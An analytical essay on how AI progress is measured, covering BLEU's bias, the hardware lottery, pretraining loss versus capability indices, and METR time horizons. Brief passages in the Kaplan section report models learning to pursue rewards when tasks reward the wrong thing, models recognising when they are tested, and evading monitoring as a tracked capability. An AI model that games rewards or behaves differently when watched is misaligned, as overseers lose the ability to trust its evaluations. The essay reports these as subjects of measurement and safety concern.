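A list of past paradigm changes in AI might include the moves from hand-written rules to statistical learning, from support vector machines to deep networks, from statistical to neural translation, from LSTMs to Transformers, and from labelled examples to pretraining on text. Suppose someone finds a metric that researchers had measured before each of these changes, and its readings have a correlation of 0.8 with the size of the advantage that the new method eventually had. To calculate how uncertain a correlation r over n cases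 is, statisticians usually convert it to

z = ½ ln[(1 + r)/(1 − r)]

which has a standard error of about 1/√(n − 3). For a correlation of 0.8, z is 1.10. With five cases the standard error is 0.71, so the 95% interval for z runs from −0.29 to 2.48. Converted back, this is a correlation between −0.28 and 0.99. The metric could be nearly perfect, or it could be slightly worse than useless.

| Past cases | 95% interval for an observed correlation of 0.8 |
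|---|---|
| 5 | −0.28 to 0.99 |
| 10 | 0.34 to 0.95 |
| 24 (as many as the checkpoint inhibitor trials) | 0.59 to 0.91 |
| 307 (as many as the recommendation tests) | 0.76 to 0.84 |

The first row is optimistic because the formula treats the cases as independent, but four of the five changes on the list involve neural networks, and each built on the ones before. Searching for the metric afterwards is also risky. Five cases can be ranked in 120 ways, so anyone who tries 120 meaningless metrics can expect one of them to produce the right order by luck.

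Researchers could make the interval much narrower by also counting smaller changes, such as new optimizers or network designs, of which there are thousands. But a metric validated on those changes may not work for a new paradigm, just as tumour shrinkage validated on chemotherapy may not be a good way to judge checkpoint inhibitors.

### BLEU and the rule-based translator

Machine translation shows how a metric can work well within one approach and fail between approaches. BLEU, the field's standard automatic score in the 2000s, compares a program's output with several human translations:

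BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^¼

Here p₁ is the share of the program's words that also occur in a human translation, p₂ is the same share for two-word sequences, and so on up to four-word sequences. BP is a penalty for translations that are too short.

*Re-evaluating the Role of BLEU in Machine Translation Research* (Callison-Burch, Osborne and Koehn, 2006) calculates the BLEU score of a clumsy translation about a man on his way to Miami. The reference translations contain 15 of its 18 single words (counting punctuation marks), 10 of its 17 pairs, 5 of its 16 triples and 3 of its 15 sequences of four. There is no length penalty, so the score is (0.83 × 0.59 × 0.31 × 0.20)^¼, or 0.42. But BLEU checks word order only within these short sequences. Cutting the translation wherever a pair has no match and shuffling the pieces gives at least 40,320 versions with a similar score, including one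 that begins "which will he was, when taken".

In a 2005 evaluation of Arabic-to-English translation by the US standards institute NIST, the entry that human judges ranked first came sixth on BLEU. English speakers had helped produce that entry by choosing between automatic translations of each phrase and editing the result. The other six entries were statistical systems of the same type, trained on the same texts, and most of them had used BLEU to tune their settings. Among those six, BLEU accounted for 87% of the variation in how well judges thought the translations kept the meaning. Across all seven entries, it accounted for only 14%.

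Callison-Burch and colleagues then compared statistical systems with Systran, a rule-based translation program. They trained one of the statistical systems on 1/64 of the data, so that its BLEU score would be only slightly higher than Systran's. Three judges rated 300 sentences from each system, and their ratings showed that Systran's BLEU score was far too low.

The paper recommends using BLEU to track changes to one system or to compare similar systems, but not to compare radically different ones. It also suggests revisiting ideas that researchers dropped because they didn't improve BLEU scores. Its findings are good evidence that a metric can be biased against a different approach, but weaker evidence that such a bias can hide the next paradigm. BLEU underrated rule-based translation, which was the older approach, and neural translation later took over.

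### Machines that suit one kind of idea

Researchers' hardware can also influence which methods score well. *The Hardware Lottery* (Hooker, 2020) uses its title for cases where an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software, and not because it is better than its rivals. Neural networks are the main example. Most of their components existed by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors handled instructions one at a time and moved data to and from memory through a single channel. This made the processors badly suited to multiplying large matrices, which is most of what a neural network does.

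Graphics processors, made for video games and animation, can do many simple calculations at once. In the 2000s, researchers began to use them for neural networks. A 2012 Google project used 16,000 processor cores to recognise cats. A year later, another team did the same task with two cores and four graphics processors. Software had also put neural networks at a disadvantage, since the standard AI languages, LISP and Prolog, suited logic-based programs and made neural networks awkward to write.

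Hardware may now give neural networks the unfair advantage. Capsule networks, an unusual design for image recognition, run reasonably well on ordinary processors but very slowly on chips specialised for matrix multiplication. According to Hooker, a new chip typically costs $30–80 million, takes two to three years to develop, and pays off only if people use it for more than three years. Manufacturers therefore prefer methods that already have customers. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) similarly warns that chips optimised for Transformers could lead researchers to neglect alternatives such as text diffusion. *First Tragedy, then Parse* (2023) repeats Kuhn's point that the reigning paradigm shapes the development of new tools, but it is less pessimistic about the consequences because researchers can write software for new kinds of hardware in advance and help create a market for them.

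The evidence is mixed on whether benchmarks misled the field about neural networks and support vector machines, although the rivalry is a popular example of this. The two approaches were nearly tied on handwritten digits in the late 1990s. In 2003, Simard, Steinkraus and Platt explained how to get good results from neural networks on document images in *Best Practices for Convolutional Neural Networks Applied to Visual Document Analysis*. Their most important advice was to make the training set as large as possible, and they enlarged their own with distorted images. So neural networks didn't look hopeless on the scores of the time, but researchers couldn't tell from those scores how much more the networks would gain from larger datasets and better hardware. Hooker also admits that it is hard to know whether a failed idea would have succeeded on different hardware.

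### Ideas that found another use

Lotfi, Iranmanesh and colleagues (2026), in *There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See*, argue that benchmarks are also bad at recognising ideas whose main use hasn't been discovered yet. One of the co-authors is Joel Lehman, who helped develop novelty search. They borrow the biological term "exaptation", which refers to a trait that evolved for one function and later took on another. Small bones in our middle ear, for example, were once part of the jaw. Research has similar cases:

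| Idea | Original purpose | Later use |
|---|---|---|
| Graphics processors | Drawing images on a screen | Training neural networks |
| The mathematics of backpropagation, which calculates how to adjust each of a network's internal numbers | Analysing rounding errors, in a Finnish master's thesis from 1970 | Training neural networks |
| U-Net, a network design | Outlining structures in medical images | Generating images |
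| Attention | Machine translation | Transformers, and later the prediction of protein structures |

An idea can be put to a new use only if someone keeps it alive until then, possibly through decades when it looks uncompetitive. Lotfi and colleagues say that benchmark culture puts a "tax" on this kind of reuse, called exaptation, by making such ideas less likely to survive. It favours researchers with a lot of computing power and engineering support, and gives little credit for value that nobody can measure yet. It also makes unconventional work harder, since a new method has to compete with baselines that have had years of tuning. The 2014 paper that introduced generative adversarial networks, in which two networks compete so that one learns to produce realistic data, did not claim better results than existing methods. One reviewer thought it might not be strong enough for the conference,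 but it was accepted and became one of the most cited papers in machine learning.

Their proposals would change how conferences and funders select work, without giving up benchmarks:

- Conferences could rank papers separately for novelty and for benchmark results, and accept the best from each list.
- They could choose partly at random between papers of similar quality, since reviewers' judgements are noisy anyway.
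- Strong disagreement between reviewers could count as a sign that a paper is interesting.
- Funders could support exploratory work for a limited time and check later what came of it.

The case for the tax relies on ideas that survived, so we can't tell from it how many didn't. Some of the examples even fit the opposite view. Attention came out of machine translation, which had used automatic scores for years, and the paper on adversarial networks passed peer review. Lotfi and colleagues also argue that if they are wrong, the only harm is "some inefficiency", whereas if they are right, the field may be filtering out what it needs most. But this argument depends on how much money moves to exploratory work and what it would otherwise have paid for, which they don't estimate.

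### Goals without a fixed target

The paper's most original claim is that benchmarks suit AI's new goals less well than its old one. The old question was whether machines can behave intelligently. Researchers could leave the definition of intelligence to philosophers and measure performance on tasks with a right answer, such as identifying whether a photograph shows a bird. The new question is whether machines can behave intelligently "such that" they are aligned with human values, interpretable and safe. Lotfi and colleagues argue that people have to work out the standard of success for this question together, and that it remains contested.

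Fairness is one of their examples, because some reasonable definitions of it are incompatible. Suppose a program predicts who will default on a loan. In one group of 100 people, 50 will default, and in another only 20. In both groups, the program catches 80% of the defaulters, and 80% of the people it flags really will default. But in the first group it wrongly flags 10 of the 50 people who would have repaid (20%), and in the second only 4 of 80 (5%). When groups default at different rates, a program can't be equal on all three measures unless it makes no mistakes, and researchers can't use a dataset to decide which measure matters most.

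The same may be true of alignment and interpretability, which have several competing definitions. If researchers all adopt one convenient metric, such as how often a model refuses harmful requests, they may get good at raising it before anyone has checked that it tracks safety.

The contrast with the old question is probably smaller than Lotfi and colleagues suggest. Intelligence has no agreed definition either, and doing well on tasks with right answers has turned out to be an imperfect substitute for it. Some safety questions, such as whether a model concealed a mistake from its user, also have factual answers once people agree on the terms. Lotfi and colleagues are more convincing about track records. Researchers have decades of practical experience with capability benchmarks but very little with safety benchmarks. Desai and colleagues' finding that safety tests with the same label often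 give conflicting results supports this concern. Lotfi and colleagues do want safety metrics, but they want them validated before anyone uses them to decide which research survives.

### How thermometers earned trust

The argument at the start of this section assumes that trust in a proxy has to come from past cases, but the history of the thermometer suggests that it may not. According to NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on a book by the philosopher Hasok Chang, scientists needed a rule to infer temperature from the height of a liquid in a tube, but they couldn't test the rule without already knowing the temperature. Different liquids also gave different readings. Mercury, alcohol and water thermometers all agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water, but when the mercury thermometer showed 50°C, the alcohol one showed 44°C and the water one showed 26°C.

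In 1772 Jean-André De Luc published tests in which he mixed hot and cold water in known amounts and calculated what the temperature should be. For a mixture that should have been at 40 degrees, on a scale where water boils at 80, a mercury thermometer showed 38.6, an alcohol thermometer 33.7 and a water thermometer 19.2. The results seemed to show that mercury was the best choice, but they relied on De Luc's assumption that each extra degree takes the same amount of heat, which others, including the chemist John Dalton, rejected.

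In the 1840s, Henri Victor Regnault found a test that needed hardly any theory. Different thermometers of a good type should at least agree with one another. Mercury thermometers failed at high temperatures. When an air thermometer showed 350°C, one mercury thermometer showed 354°C and another, made of a different glass, showed 360.5°C. Air thermometers passed, as two filled with air at different densities stayed within 0.3 degrees of each other up to about 340°C.

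Regnault's test could be used to identify a bad thermometer but not to prove that a consistent one was right, because two types might each have passed and still disagreed with each other. According to Mapping Ignorance's *How scientists made temperature measurable*, Chang thinks scientists had to judge when the agreement was good enough to build on. Chang calls the larger process "epistemic iteration", which The HPS Podcast describes as starting from an imperfect position and using the results of the inquiry to correct it.

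Researchers could test a metric for paradigms in a similar way, by checking whether it ranks approaches in the same order when another laboratory repeats the measurement on other data and hardware. Some current measures would fail. For example, two careful studies ranked the optimizers Mars and Muon in opposite orders, apparently because they used different batch sizes.

This is a useful way to reject metrics, and it doesn't require any examples of past paradigm changes. But the analogy is imperfect. Thermometers had two fixed points that everyone could reproduce, and scientists could repeat the measurements as often as they liked. Temperature also has only one value in a given situation, while an approach may be promising with one budget and hopeless with another.

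### What the 2012 result shows

The strongest evidence against the argument is that benchmarks did register the last big changes. The ImageNet contest was open to any method, and no deep network won in its first two years. When AlexNet won by a clear margin in 2012, the field quickly changed direction. In translation, Lotfi and colleagues mention neural attempts from as early as 1997. Statistical systems dominated for many years afterwards, but benchmarks showed the improvement once neural systems became competitive in the mid-2010s. So a test developed under one paradigm can still show progress made under the next.

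However, these benchmarks showed the promise of neural networks only after the networks had caught up. Researchers had trained deep convolutional networks with backpropagation as early as 1989, so a funder who waited for them to win an image recognition benchmark would have waited 23 years. By then there was also much less need for a forecast, because the networks' success was already obvious.

ImageNet also suited neural networks, because it had a very large number of labelled images and graphics processors were available to handle them. An approach whose strength was learning from a handful of examples would have had little chance to show it there. The 2012 result is therefore good evidence that benchmarks can reveal the promise of a new paradigm that is strong in the things they measure, but weaker evidence that they can do so for a paradigm with other strengths.

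Even late recognition is valuable, because a mistaken judgement can still be corrected. In both cases, though, this was possible only because some researchers had kept working on neural networks while other methods performed better.

### Measures that may not favour anyone

A metric might avoid some of these problems if it didn't depend on any particular approach. One candidate is learning efficiency, the number of examples a system needs to reach a given level of skill. Hooker points out that human brains learn from far fewer labelled examples than deep networks do, so today's methods may leave a lot of room for improvement. But learning efficiency is hard to compare because systems start with different amounts of knowledge. A language model may learn a new task from three examples, but only after being trained on a large part of the internet. Chollet's definition of intelligence takes prior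 knowledge into account, but there is no agreed way to measure how much a system has.

Another candidate is the slope of a scaling curve, which would credit a method for improving fast even if it starts out behind. But researchers have to choose which resource to count. Suppose a new method needs half as many arithmetic operations as a Transformer, but existing chips carry out its operations at a tenth of the speed. It would be twice as efficient measured in operations, but would take five times as long to run. Counting operations removes much of the hardware lottery, but it doesn't make sense for some machines, such as analog devices whose physical processes don't divide into separate operations. Researchers could compare energy use instead, but that would again favour methods that already have efficient chips.

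Both measures would be fairer to unusual approaches than a leaderboard is, but a fair measure can still be uninformative. Gundlach and colleagues found that Transformers improved faster with size than LSTMs, which is some evidence that slopes are informative. But this is a single case, and they measured it years after it was clear which design had won.

### The ideas nobody pursued

Past cases are also hard to learn from because researchers only see what happened to the ideas someone pursued. Suppose a funder scores 20 proposals and supports the ten with the highest scores, and eight of them succeed. The funder can't tell from this whether the scores were useful, because its records don't show how many of the ten rejected proposals would have succeeded. If eight would have, the scores didn't help the funder choose, and if none would have, the scores were very good at predicting success.

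Lotfi and colleagues accept that nobody can observe the innovations that were lost. They compare the situation to conservation biology, where people protect many species without knowing which will prove essential. They also cite observable signs of narrowing, such as a study's finding that the range of topics in AI research had stopped growing. These are reasonable grounds for keeping some variety, though a field may also narrow because it has correctly dropped its worst ideas.

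A funder could learn more by funding a few low-scoring proposals chosen at random. In the example, if eight of the ten rejected proposals would have succeeded, the chance that two random picks would both fail is 2/10 × 1/9, or about 2%. Two failures would be fairly strong evidence that the scores had some value. The lotteries that Lotfi and colleagues propose are more limited, because they only choose between papers of similar quality.

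Recording whether each grant succeeded would work best for ordinary projects that succeed or fail within a few years. A new paradigm may need decades of work by many people, as well as hardware that doesn't exist yet. A funder who gave a small grant to a neural network project in 1990 would probably have recorded it as a failure by 2000.

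## Pretraining loss and capability indices as single measures of progress

A funder who can't measure how promising a new paradigm is might still want to know how fast the current one is advancing, since the new one would have to keep up. The rate of progress should be easier to measure, because researchers have hundreds of language models to compare, but most benchmarks don't stay useful long enough to show a trend.

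The newsletter Understanding AI traces the history of the knowledge test MMLU, which is typical of benchmarks. GPT-2 scored 32.4%, not much better than the 25% expected from guessing. GPT-3, the best model when the test appeared in 2020, scored 43.9%. GPT-4 reached 86.4% in 2023, GPT-4o 88.7% in 2024, and GPT-4.1 90.2% in 2025. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, so a model can hardly score much above 93% without cheating, and companies have stopped reporting their scores.

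Researchers call a benchmark saturated when the best models score so close to the maximum that it no longer separates them. Benchmarks can also fail to separate weak models. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) points out that a bad model and an extremely bad one may both score 0%. A benchmark is informative only while models score between these extremes, and models now pass through that range quickly. Comparing a model from 2020 with one from 2026 therefore requires a scale that covers a wider range of ability.

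### Pachocki's case for loss

In November 2026 Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, proposed going back to pretraining loss. He published the loss of 13 OpenAI models since GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT, and suggested that all developers use this number to compare models and agree on safety limits.

The argument for pretraining loss is that most of a model's intelligence comes from pretraining, and that later techniques, such as reinforcement learning, mostly bring out abilities the network already has in latent form. If so, loss on held-out text is the natural measure of progress. Loss has also outlasted individual benchmarks. OpenAI has tracked it all along, while the benchmarks of GPT-2's time were largely saturated by GPT-4, and most modern ones would have been pointless for GPT-2.

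| Loss | Perplexity | Abilities that Pachocki links to it |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive reasoning in steps |
| 0.76 (a later model) | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Unknown, but probably transformative |

From the first ChatGPT to a system that solves open problems in mathematics, the loss therefore fell only from the equivalent of choosing among 2.7 equally likely tokens to choosing among 2.1. Pachocki stresses that nobody could have known beforehand which abilities would appear at which loss. The table is thus little help in predicting what a loss of 0.69 will bring. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes the newsletter thezvi, adds that the mathematical results may not have come from the lower loss, since nearly everything about the models was improving at the same time.

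The belief behind the proposal predates it. In a conversation about GPT-4.5, excerpted in a page of notes titled *GPT 4.5*, one of the model's developers said that "lower test loss means greater intelligence" and called the connection magical.

Pachocki concedes four weaknesses:

- Developers test on different texts and train on different mixtures of data, which makes their losses hard to compare.
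- Loss doesn't correspond to any task that people care about.
- It doesn't register advances outside pretraining. In particular, step-by-step reasoning makes models far more capable without lowering their loss.
- Nobody knows the floor, the lowest loss that is possible, and progress will seem to slow as models approach it.

The test text is also unusual because it comes from OpenAI's internal code. Pachocki chose it because OpenAI relies on this measure most today. Other people are unlikely to have posted this private code on the web, where it could get into the training data. But outsiders can't repeat the measurement without OpenAI's help. Pachocki also warns that predicting code would be a poor proxy for the general abilities of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data. Lourie and colleagues had found a similar problem when their choice of text for measuring loss changed which training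 data looked better.

### Tokens and bytes

Loss is an average per token, and developers use different tokenizers, the programs that split text into tokens. When one tokenizer splits a word in two that another keeps whole, the second half is often easy to guess from the first. This lowers the average loss, although the model is no better at predicting the word.

Suppose two laboratories test their models on the same 1,000 bytes of text. A byte is a unit of storage that usually holds one character of English or of program code, so its size doesn't depend on the tokenizer. To compare the models fairly, we can add up the loss over the whole text and divide by the number of bytes:

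bits per byte = (loss per token × number of tokens) / (ln 2 × number of bytes)

Dividing by ln 2 converts natural logarithms into bits.

| | Laboratory A | Laboratory B |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens | 250 | 320 |
| Loss per token | 0.80 | 0.65 |
| Total loss | 200 | 208 |
| Bits per byte | 0.289 | 0.300 |

B has a much lower loss per token, but A predicts the text better. If the industry had agreed to stop at a loss of 0.70 per token, B would have had to stop and A could have carried on.

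Davidmanheim (*OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, 2026) says that Anthropic's models would look closer to any fixed limit than OpenAI's because they use many more tokens per word. OpenAI employees quickly replied that they weren't proposing a specific rule and that adjusting for the difference wasn't hard.

The tokenizer may also have distorted OpenAI's own curve. thezvi mentions a concern that OpenAI didn't correct for its change of tokenizer between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. The newer tokenizer's vocabulary is about twice as large, which tends to produce longer tokens that are harder to predict. The loss fell only from 0.91 to 0.904 between the two models, and the tokenizer change could be hiding some real progress.

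Measuring loss in bits per byte would remove the effect of tokenizers, but laboratories would still have to use the same text. Microsoft has done this once, measuring its MAI-2 base model on OpenAI's code with OpenAI's permission. The loss was 0.819, close to that of the model underlying GPT-5.6 Sol. The two companies use the same tokenizer, so the losses did not need to be converted.

### Kaplan's reply

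Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and lead author of the 2020 scaling laws paper, answered on 4 December with Anthropic's own loss curve. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining. He objects to using it as a limit, mainly because loss doesn't depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining.

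Kaplan compared the losses of several models with their scores on an index of general capability. IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议*, a Chinese news report, gives these figures for OpenAI's models:

| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 to reason at length before answering. This raised their scores by 15 to 22 points over GPT-4o, with almost no change in loss. GPT-4.5 had more intensive pretraining but not the same training in reasoning. A limit at a loss of 0.89 would have blocked GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, although o3 scored 12 points higher. Three versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet (3.5, 3.6 and 3.7) also had nearly equal losses, but scored 130, 133 and 140.

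OpenAI's longer record supports Kaplan. thezvi notes that GPT-5.2's loss differed little from that of GPT-4, released almost three years earlier. Someone who tracked only loss would have missed most of OpenAI's progress in that period.

However, outsiders can't check the capability scores, which come from Anthropic's internal version of a public index. The internal version uses about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private. *Epoch AI*, a reference page on the organisation behind the public index, says that the internal and public scores aren't directly comparable.

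Pachocki also has a reasonable answer to the example of GPT-4.5 and o3. If loss measures what later training could bring out, GPT-4.5 may have had more potential than o3, and the same training in reasoning might have made it more capable. Someone who worries about what developers will do with a model next year would then have a reason to stop GPT-4.5 before o3. I think this is a fair defence of loss as an early warning, but it doesn't help a regulator who needs to know what a model can do today. Pachocki had proposed limits based on loss "and other measurements", so the two disagree less than they appear to in the exchange.

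Kaplan's second objection, reported in 凤凰网科技's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), is that companies could game a limit on loss. Researchers normally compete to lower the loss, which takes real work. Under a limit, a company would want a higher loss, and it could easily get one by changing how it trains the model, without making the model weaker. For instance, it might leave some code out of pretraining and teach it afterwards. Zach Stein-Perlman makes the same complaint in the comments on Davidmanheim's post. Davidmanheim answers that loss is harder to game than most plausible metrics, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a known test set would be trivial. The long record of loss as a research metric is therefore little evidence about how it would work as a limit, because companies would have the opposite incentive.

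The third objection is that limiting only pretraining would push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which Kaplan considers more likely to produce misaligned behaviour. A model trained on rewards may learn to pursue the score when the task rewards the wrong thing. Anthropic trains models in thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and says that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. Kaplan also notes that Anthropic's automated misalignment scores fell as the pretrained models got larger, from 3.19 for Haiku 5.5 to 2.67 for Fable 5.2. This is weaker evidence, as Kaplan partly acknowledges, because models increasingly recognise when they are being tested.

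Kaplan would therefore track loss, capability once all training is done, the ability to evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. To measure this capability, researchers need some way to combine many benchmarks into one number.

### How a capability index works

The best-known attempt is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research organisation Epoch AI. It uses item response theory, a method from educational testing that places people and exam questions on one scale. Here the models take the place of the people, and each benchmark takes the place of a question. The expected score of a model with capability C on a benchmark with difficulty D is

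score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

This gives an S-shaped curve. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%, a much weaker one scores close to 0%, and a much stronger one close to 100%. The slope α determines how quickly scores rise in between. (A test that people can partly pass by guessing needs a correction at the bottom.)

To find a capability from a score s, we turn the formula around:

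C = D + (1/α) × ln[s / (1 − s)]

Suppose two benchmarks both have a slope of 1, and we set the difficulty of the easier one at 0. We test an older model only on the easy benchmark, and it scores 50%, so its capability is 0. We test a newer model only on the hard one, and it scores 90%. These two models have no benchmark in common, but a third model scores 95% on the easy benchmark and 72% on the hard one. Its capability is ln(0.95/0.05), or 2.9. Its 72% score puts it 0.9 above the difficulty of the hard benchmark, which must therefore be 2.0. The newer model's 90% score puts it 2.2 above that difficulty, so its capability is 4.2.

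Ho and colleagues did this for around 200 models and 40 benchmarks at once, finding the capabilities, difficulties and slopes that best fit all the existing scores. As long as old and new benchmarks overlap in this way, saturation does little harm, because new benchmarks can extend the scale upwards. Ho and colleagues also estimated that the training compute developers needed to reach the same capability fell about sixfold each year.

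A capability index has no natural unit, so someone has to choose its scale. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) uses a scale that sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Ho and colleagues admit that a single number oversimplifies, and that the index has most of the faults of its benchmarks. If developers train for particular tests, the index rises along with their scores. The assumption that one number can measure capability is especially strong for unusual systems. The Tiny Recursive Model, for example, solves grid puzzles. If its score on ARC-AGI-1 were its only result, the formula would rate it as highly as a general-purpose language model with the same score. Funders would most like to have an index for new approaches, but these usually start with results on very few tasks, which makes an index least reliable for them.

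### Measuring difficulty in hours

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, takes the difficulty of a task from people instead of from the models' results. It times skilled people on each task and asks how long a task can be before a model fails half the time. METR (2026) describes the version it was using in March 2026, which had about 230 tasks, from one second to more than 20 hours of human work. Each model typically attempts every task eight times. Its chance of success on a task that takes a person time t is

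p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(ln h − ln t)))

This is the same curve as in the index, with the logarithm of human working time as the difficulty. The fitted value h is the model's time horizon, the length at which it should succeed 50% of the time. The slope β then gives the horizon for any other success rate p:

horizon = h × (1/p − 1)^(1/β)

Claude Opus 4.6, the leading model on this measure in March 2026, had a 50% horizon of 12 hours. If we assume a slope of 0.6, its horizons at higher success rates are much shorter.

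| Required success rate | Time horizon |
|---|---|
| 50% | 12 hours |
| 80% | 1 hour 11 minutes |
| 98% | About 1 minute |

So a horizon of 12 hours doesn't mean that people can hand over any task that takes less than 12 hours. METR (2026) warned of this misreading in January, because some tasks are worth automating only if the model succeeds at least 98% of the time. (The last row extrapolates a long way, so the exact figure shouldn't be taken seriously.)

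The estimates for the best models were also uncertain, since few tasks were long enough to challenge them. *How to game the METR plot* had complained about an earlier round that only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that mattered, so one or two lucky successes could noticeably lengthen the horizon. In March the confidence intervals often extended by a factor of two in each direction. When METR left out the tasks it had published, the horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. Anthropic said it hadn't trained on those tasks, and METR suspects that a handful of tasks had a large influence on the estimate.

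The hours are approximate. METR estimates that 80% of individual human timings are within about a factor of three of a task's true length. If no one had completed a task under timed conditions, a researcher estimated its length, and 80% of those estimates are within a factor of four.

In another check, METR changed the results of Opus 4.6 so that it succeeded on every task shorter than 15 minutes. Its 50% horizon fell from 12 hours to 9. Failures on very easy tasks had made the fitted curve shallower, which lengthened the 50% horizon. Without them the curve became steeper, and the 80% horizon almost doubled to over 2 hours. A model can therefore improve on some tasks, get worse on none, and still have a shorter 50% horizon.

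In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) concluded in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that these capabilities were also becoming harder to measure. METR has added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some of these tasks require judgement. When models designed new AI evaluations, METR's staff considered none of them useful, and models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

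Figures from real work are another reason for caution. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates that its coding agents completed 23% of two-to-four-hour internal research tasks on their own in March 2026, and 46% in October. The curve I assumed for Opus 4.6 gives a success rate of about 70% for a three-hour task. The gap is large, but it can't be interpreted precisely because the models and tasks differ. OpenAI's completion rate also varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for model-serving systems.

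Naam concludes from such data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that benchmark horizons greatly overstate the length of tasks AI can complete in practice, and that the gap is growing. The first claim seems right for research at OpenAI, though "wrong" is harsh because the chart's makers had warned against using it this way. An automatic test needs a clear definition of success, which much real work lacks.

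### An order without a unit

Measuring the speed of progress requires more than an accurate ranking of models. Epoch AI reports that the best score on its index grew almost twice as fast over the last two years as over the two years before. This comparison assumes that a one-point gain represents as much progress at the top of the scale as lower down, but critics object that nothing guarantees this.

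The objection can be made precise. With a slope of 1, the formula for the index is equivalent to

score = A / (A + B), where A = e^C and B = e^D

A is as good a measure of capability as C, since both predict exactly the same benchmark scores. Suppose the best model gains one unit of C every year, so that its progress measured by C is steady. Over the same years, A rises from 1 to 2.7, 7.4 and 20.1, so progress measured by A accelerates. No benchmark result could show whether progress is really steady or accelerating.

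The choice of S-curve matters too. Suppose the best model scores 50% on a benchmark one year, 90% the next and 99% the year after. The table converts these scores into capability using three curves. Epoch uses the logistic curve, and METR tried the Cauchy curve as an alternative in its March analysis.

| Curve | Gain in the first year | Gain in the second year | Apparent change in speed |
|---|---|---|---|
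| Normal | 1.28 | 1.04 | 18% slower |
| Logistic | 2.20 | 2.40 | 9% faster |
| Cauchy | 3.08 | 28.7 | 9 times as fast |

A real index is less sensitive than this, because it uses many benchmarks and most models have some scores near the middle, where the curves are similar. But the example shows how much the result can depend on the assumed curve. Early thermometers had the same problem, since different liquids agreed at two fixed points but not in between. Two versions of an index that are both fixed at 130 and 150 can also disagree between those points if they assume different curves.

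Loss has a unit, but it isn't a unit of capability. We could try to measure what share of the avoidable loss each improvement removed, but the answer depends on the unknown floor. If the floor is 0.3, going from 0.99 to 0.91 removed 12% of the avoidable loss and going from 0.76 to 0.70 would remove 13%, so the two steps are about equal. If the floor is 0.6, they remove 21% and 38%, so the second step is nearly twice as large.

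Eight hours are twice as long as four, but whether progress appears to accelerate still depends on the scale. If the horizon doubles every four months, from one hour to two, four and eight, progress is accelerating when we count hours and steady when we count doublings. Epoch uses the logarithm because it makes the trend roughly straight, but that doesn't show that each doubling is an equal gain in capability. METR also warns that doubling the horizon doesn't double the degree of automation. A model that needs half as many human interventions will probably fail in more complicated ways, so each intervention takes more work.

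Despite this objection, several useful comparisons are still valid because they don't require a unit of capability. If one company's model reaches a certain score in January and a rival's reaches it in July, the rival is six months behind on any scale that preserves the order. We can also compare how much compute models need for a given capability, because the models are at the same level. A limit on capability requires only a ranking of models, but the ranking has to be correct, and GPT-4.5 and o3 show that pretraining loss can rank models incorrectly.

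An abrupt change of speed also shows up on either scale. If capability C rises by one unit a year and then suddenly by two, A grows at a rate of A per year just before the change and 2A just after it, which is still a doubling. Any smooth conversion between scales stretches progress just before and just after the break equally. The missing unit is therefore a serious problem for comparing distant periods and identifying gradual acceleration, but much less so for identifying a sudden break.

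### Did progress speed up in 2026?

This can test whether loss and the indices measure the same thing. If both were smooth functions of a single underlying capability, a sudden break in one would appear in the other on the same date and with the same factor.

Pretraining loss and capability indices diverged in 2026. Cotra and Denain (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. Neither Epoch's index nor METR's capability index had a corresponding break, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

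The factor of seven is based on only 13 models, and it varies from about four to ten depending on how METR fits the trend. Most of the earlier fall happened between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so the slow early rate is an average of one large drop and a long plateau. The philosopher Toby Ord suspects that the curve's shape is a measurement artefact, but the break remains under every reasonable fit.

gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, gives a fairly ordinary explanation for the break, arguing that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research and computing power within a few months. Pachocki likewise attributes the acceleration mostly to long-term research and investment in compute, and less to automation.

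This doesn't explain why the indices didn't move. Three METR researchers suggest that models also differ in how well they use additional output tokens, for instance to reason for longer. Benchmarks usually let models write as much as they need, so progress in this skill raises an index without lowering the loss. OpenAI may have relied mostly on improving this skill before 2026 and on pretraining afterwards, with the index rising steadily throughout. METR presents this as a hypothesis, but it fits Kaplan's figures for o1 and o3 well.

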